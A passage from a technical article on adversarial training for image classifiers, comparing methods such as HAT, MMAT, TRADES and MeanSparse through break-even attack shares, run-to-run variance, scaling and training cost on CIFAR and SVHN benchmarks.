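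The mean and the ratio also rank stronger methods differently. Wang and Liu compare RPAT++, which adds their method to ReBAT, with KD+SWA, which combines distillation with weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, KD+SWA has the higher mean (66.94 against 66.82), but RPAT++ has the higher ratio (63.07 against 62.56).

The ratio does not reliably show whether a network favours one kind of accuracy over the other, although Wang and Liu interpret a low ratio as a sign that it may. A network with 60% clean and 60% robust accuracy has a ratio of 60, and so does one with 90% clean and 45% robust accuracy.

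A worse flaw of the mean is that a network with no robustness can still score well on it. *VanillaBench* uses 72.92% as the accuracy of an ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. If that network fails under every attack, its mean is still 36.46, which is higher than the means of GAIRAT (35.90) and MAIL (31.60) in the CIFAR-100 table that Wang and Liu compiled for the same architecture.

*VanillaBench* reports the two accuracies separately on the grounds that any single number hides information. A combined score, for example, hides an assumption about how often attacks happen.

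### Expected accuracy when some inputs are attacked

Suppose that an attacker alters a share $q$ of the inputs and leaves the rest alone. The network's expected accuracy is then

$$(1 - q)\,c + q\,r$$

The mean is this formula with $q = 0.5$. Near the accuracies in the table, ranking by the natural-robustness ratio is like setting $q$ to about 0.76. Few people who deploy a classifier expect attacks on even half of its inputs.

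When one network leads by $\Delta c$ in clean accuracy and the other by $\Delta r$ in robust accuracy, they tie at

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + \Delta r}$$

HAT's clean accuracy is 0.63 points higher than MMAT's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.21 points lower. The two methods are equally accurate overall when attackers alter 0.63/(0.63 + 1.21), or about 34%, of the inputs, and HAT is better when they alter less.

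Ordinary training belongs in this comparison too. *VanillaBench* reports 93.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, and the calculation below assumes that this network misclassifies every attacked image.

| Method | 5% attacked | 20% attacked | 80% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.37% | 74.42% | 18.60% |
| Standard adversarial | 81.71% | 76.33% | 54.84% |
| TRADES | 79.91% | 74.92% | 54.98% |
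| HAT | 84.02% | 78.22% | 55.01% |
| MMAT | 83.48% | 77.95% | 55.86% |

Ordinary training beats HAT until the attacked share reaches about 13%, so HAT is the best of the five only between 13% and 34%. Below 13%, on this measure, every adversarially trained network in the table loses more from its lower clean accuracy than it gains from its robustness.

On SVHN, MMAT leads TRADES by 2.20 points in clean accuracy and trails it by 1.31 points under AutoAttack. The two methods have equal overall accuracy when attackers alter 2.20/3.51, or about 63%, of the inputs, so TRADES is the better choice only if attackers alter a larger share.

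These shares treat all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as one on an ordinary input, the formula becomes

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + k\,\Delta r}$$

With $k = 10$, MMAT overtakes HAT at about 5% instead of 34%, and ordinary training at 1.6% instead of 14%. A filter for banned images, for example, might justify a large $k$, because the people who alter their uploads are the ones it has to stop.

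The formula also assumes that attackers pick their images at random. An attacker with many images can submit only those that fool the network. Accuracy on attacked inputs may then be close to zero for any network in the table, in which case a lead of one or two points in robust accuracy matters very little.

Attackers who can't access the network change the calculation differently. When Liang and colleagues attacked HAT with examples made on MMAT, HAT's accuracy was 64.64%. In the reverse test, MMAT's accuracy was 64.11%. With those figures, HAT leads on both measures, so there is no break-even share.

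### How uncertain the break-even shares are

A break-even share is a ratio of small differences, so small errors in the accuracies change it a lot. Liang and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 typically had standard deviations of about 0.25 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 in AutoAttack accuracy. If HAT and MMAT vary as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points in clean accuracy and 0.42 in robust accuracy. Shifting both differences by one standard deviation in opposite directions moves the break-even share from 0.34 to either 0.15 or 0.55, depending on which difference increases.

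Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's published results for HAT lead to the opposite advice, because their network has lower clean accuracy than MMAT but higher accuracy under AutoAttack. By their results, HAT is the better choice when attackers alter more than 42% of the inputs, whereas with the rerun it was better when they altered less than 34%. On SVHN, HAT is better than MMAT by their results when more than 35% of the inputs are altered, but the rerun was worse than MMAT on both measures.

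Some comparisons are less sensitive to random variation. On CIFAR-100, RAAT's clean accuracy is 0.66 points lower than the published figure for HAT, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.90 points higher, so RAAT is better overall when more than about 26% of inputs are attacked. The standard deviations are at most 0.26 points, well below both differences. But the two sets of figures come from different papers, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

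### The gap to ordinary training

The differences between these methods are small compared with the clean accuracy they all lose. Standard adversarial training in Liang and colleagues' comparison scores 9.52 points below the 93.02% of the ordinarily trained ResNet-18. MMAT recovers 1.82 of those points (19%), and HAT recovers 2.45 (26%).

*VanillaBench* measures this gap for 186 published robust networks. It compares each with ordinary networks of the same architecture, where a published figure exists, and with the most accurate ordinary network on the dataset. The table gives the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column covers only the ten most robust networks in each group.

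| Dataset and budget | Same architecture | Best ordinary network | Ten most robust, against best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.92 | 12.01 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.04 | 7.71 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 13.96 | 29.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.52 | 17.88 | 13.06 |

The first column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. The second is more relevant to someone who can deploy any classifier, since an ordinary network can have whatever architecture is most accurate.

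Even the first column may be too low for some networks. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 trained on additional data, while many of the ordinary networks they are compared with probably did not. The architecture figures also come from different published sources with different training recipes. Only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks have exact matches.

### More images and larger networks

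Additional training images improve robustness far more than switching between HAT and MMAT. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli used HAT to train networks on images generated by a diffusion model and on additional photographs with machine-assigned labels. All the networks below use a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Additional images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 84.90% | 49.08% |
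| PreActResNet-18 | Generated | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Photographs | 89.02% | 57.67% |
| WRN-28-10 | Generated | 88.16% | 60.97% |
| WRN-34-10 | Photographs | 91.47% | 62.83% |

Among small networks of nearly the same design, those trained with generated images have 8.01 points more robustness and 1.96 points more clean accuracy. Not all of this gain is due to the images, because the example command for training with additional data also runs for 400 epochs instead of 50 and adds weight averaging and label smoothing. Moving from the small network to WRN-28-10, still with generated images, adds another 3.88 points of robustness and 1.30 of clean accuracy.

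Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this approach can go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. With good images, the best network size grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grows as computation to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more computation, the best network is therefore about 9 times larger and is trained on about 11 times as many images.

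The fit showed that earlier work had used training computation inefficiently. The previous record on CIFAR-10 was 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, set by a network with 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation by training a smaller network, with 79 million parameters, on more images. Their largest network, WRN-94-16, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

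That network was trained with TRADES at a uniform budget of 8/255, without helper examples or separate budgets for images near the boundary, yet it beats every HAT and MMAT result above on both measures. Its break-even share is about 3% against an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 (96.00% in *VanillaBench*) and about 7% against the best ordinary network (99.50%). Scale therefore does much more than the choice of method to reduce the accuracy that robust training loses on clean images. Combining scale with a compact-boundary method might improve results further, but showing this would require a comparison at equal computation.

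Scaling also has limits. Training the largest network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, at about 90% under attack, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Prach and Lampert studied networks with guaranteed robustness, designed so that their output can't change faster than their input. Training on generated images helped, but the gains faded unless the network grew too. They suspect that the lower quality of generated images is part of the reason.

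### The leading networks in 2026

The highest AutoAttack score that *VanillaBench* lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, from a modified WRN-94-16 network with 93.6% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) left the network's trained parameters unchanged and added a step before each activation function. The step replaces any value within a set threshold of its channel's average with that average. For example, if the average is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, every value from 0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0.2, so an attacker can no longer exploit small variations in that range.

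Sources from 2026 disagree about whether this network ranks first. *VanillaBench* puts it first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to the unmodified network from Bartoldson and colleagues. They probably disagree because they use results from different attacks. RobustBench is meant to show the best known robust accuracy and accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attack reduced MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.67% of the network that Amini and colleagues started from. If the same happens on CIFAR-10, the gain of 1.57 points may also disappear.

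Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has slowed. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, found no RobustBench network newer than 2024. But the leaderboard depends on submissions, so better networks may exist elsewhere.

### Training time and tuning

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training update with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary update. The table uses this estimate to show roughly how much compute complete training runs take if every network trains for the same number of epochs, with one ordinary run counted as 1.

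| Method | Networks to train | Approximate cost | Main added settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 1 | 9 | None |
| TRADES | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| HAT | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| MMAT | 3 | 27 | 7 |

HAT's total includes its ordinary network and its helper examples, and all three of MMAT's networks need adversarial training. Liang and colleagues expect their budgets to transfer to other defences. Reusing the published budgets and thresholds removes the need for the strategy network and reduces the total to about 18, if the thresholds suit the new network.

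MMAT's seven settings are two logit thresholds, three budgets, the teacher's budget and the teacher's weight. Trying two alternative values of each, one at a time, takes 14 more runs, compared with 4 for HAT and 2 for TRADES. With the computation needed for one complete MMAT run, a user could train three TRADES networks with different weights and keep the one that best fits the expected share of attacks. Published comparisons usually test each method with only one combination of values, so they don't show whether MMAT would still perform best if every method had the same amount of computation.

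### Attacks larger than ε

The break-even shares so far assume that attackers stay within the 8/255 budget. Larger attacks favour networks with surplus margin, which compact-boundary methods try to remove. Xu and colleagues' AutoAttack results for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 show how much this can matter. Standard adversarial training had 85.65% clean accuracy and TRADES had 82.92%.

| Attack budget | Standard | TRADES | Share above which TRADES is better |
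|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 53.20% | 54.28% | 0.72 |
| 12/255 | 32.94% | 36.65% | 0.42 |
| 16/255 | 16.12% | 21.59% | 0.33 |

TRADES is worth using at 8/255 only if attackers alter most of the inputs, but at 16/255 it is worth using if they alter at least a third. If attackers use a mixture of budgets, $r$ in the formula should be the average robust accuracy over that mixture.

MMAT and HAT have no published results of this kind, but the accuracy they lose at larger budgets could easily change which method to choose. In Liang and colleagues' measurements, TRADES left more training images with large margins than MMAT did. If TRADES's lead on SVHN grew from 1.31 points at 8/255 to 4 points at 12/255, the share at which it becomes the better choice would fall from 0.63 to 0.35.

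Training at a larger budget restores the protection but lowers clean accuracy across all inputs. When Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained HAT at 12/255 instead of 8/255, clean accuracy fell by 5.60 points. That drop is more than twice HAT's gain over standard adversarial training in Liang and colleagues' comparison.
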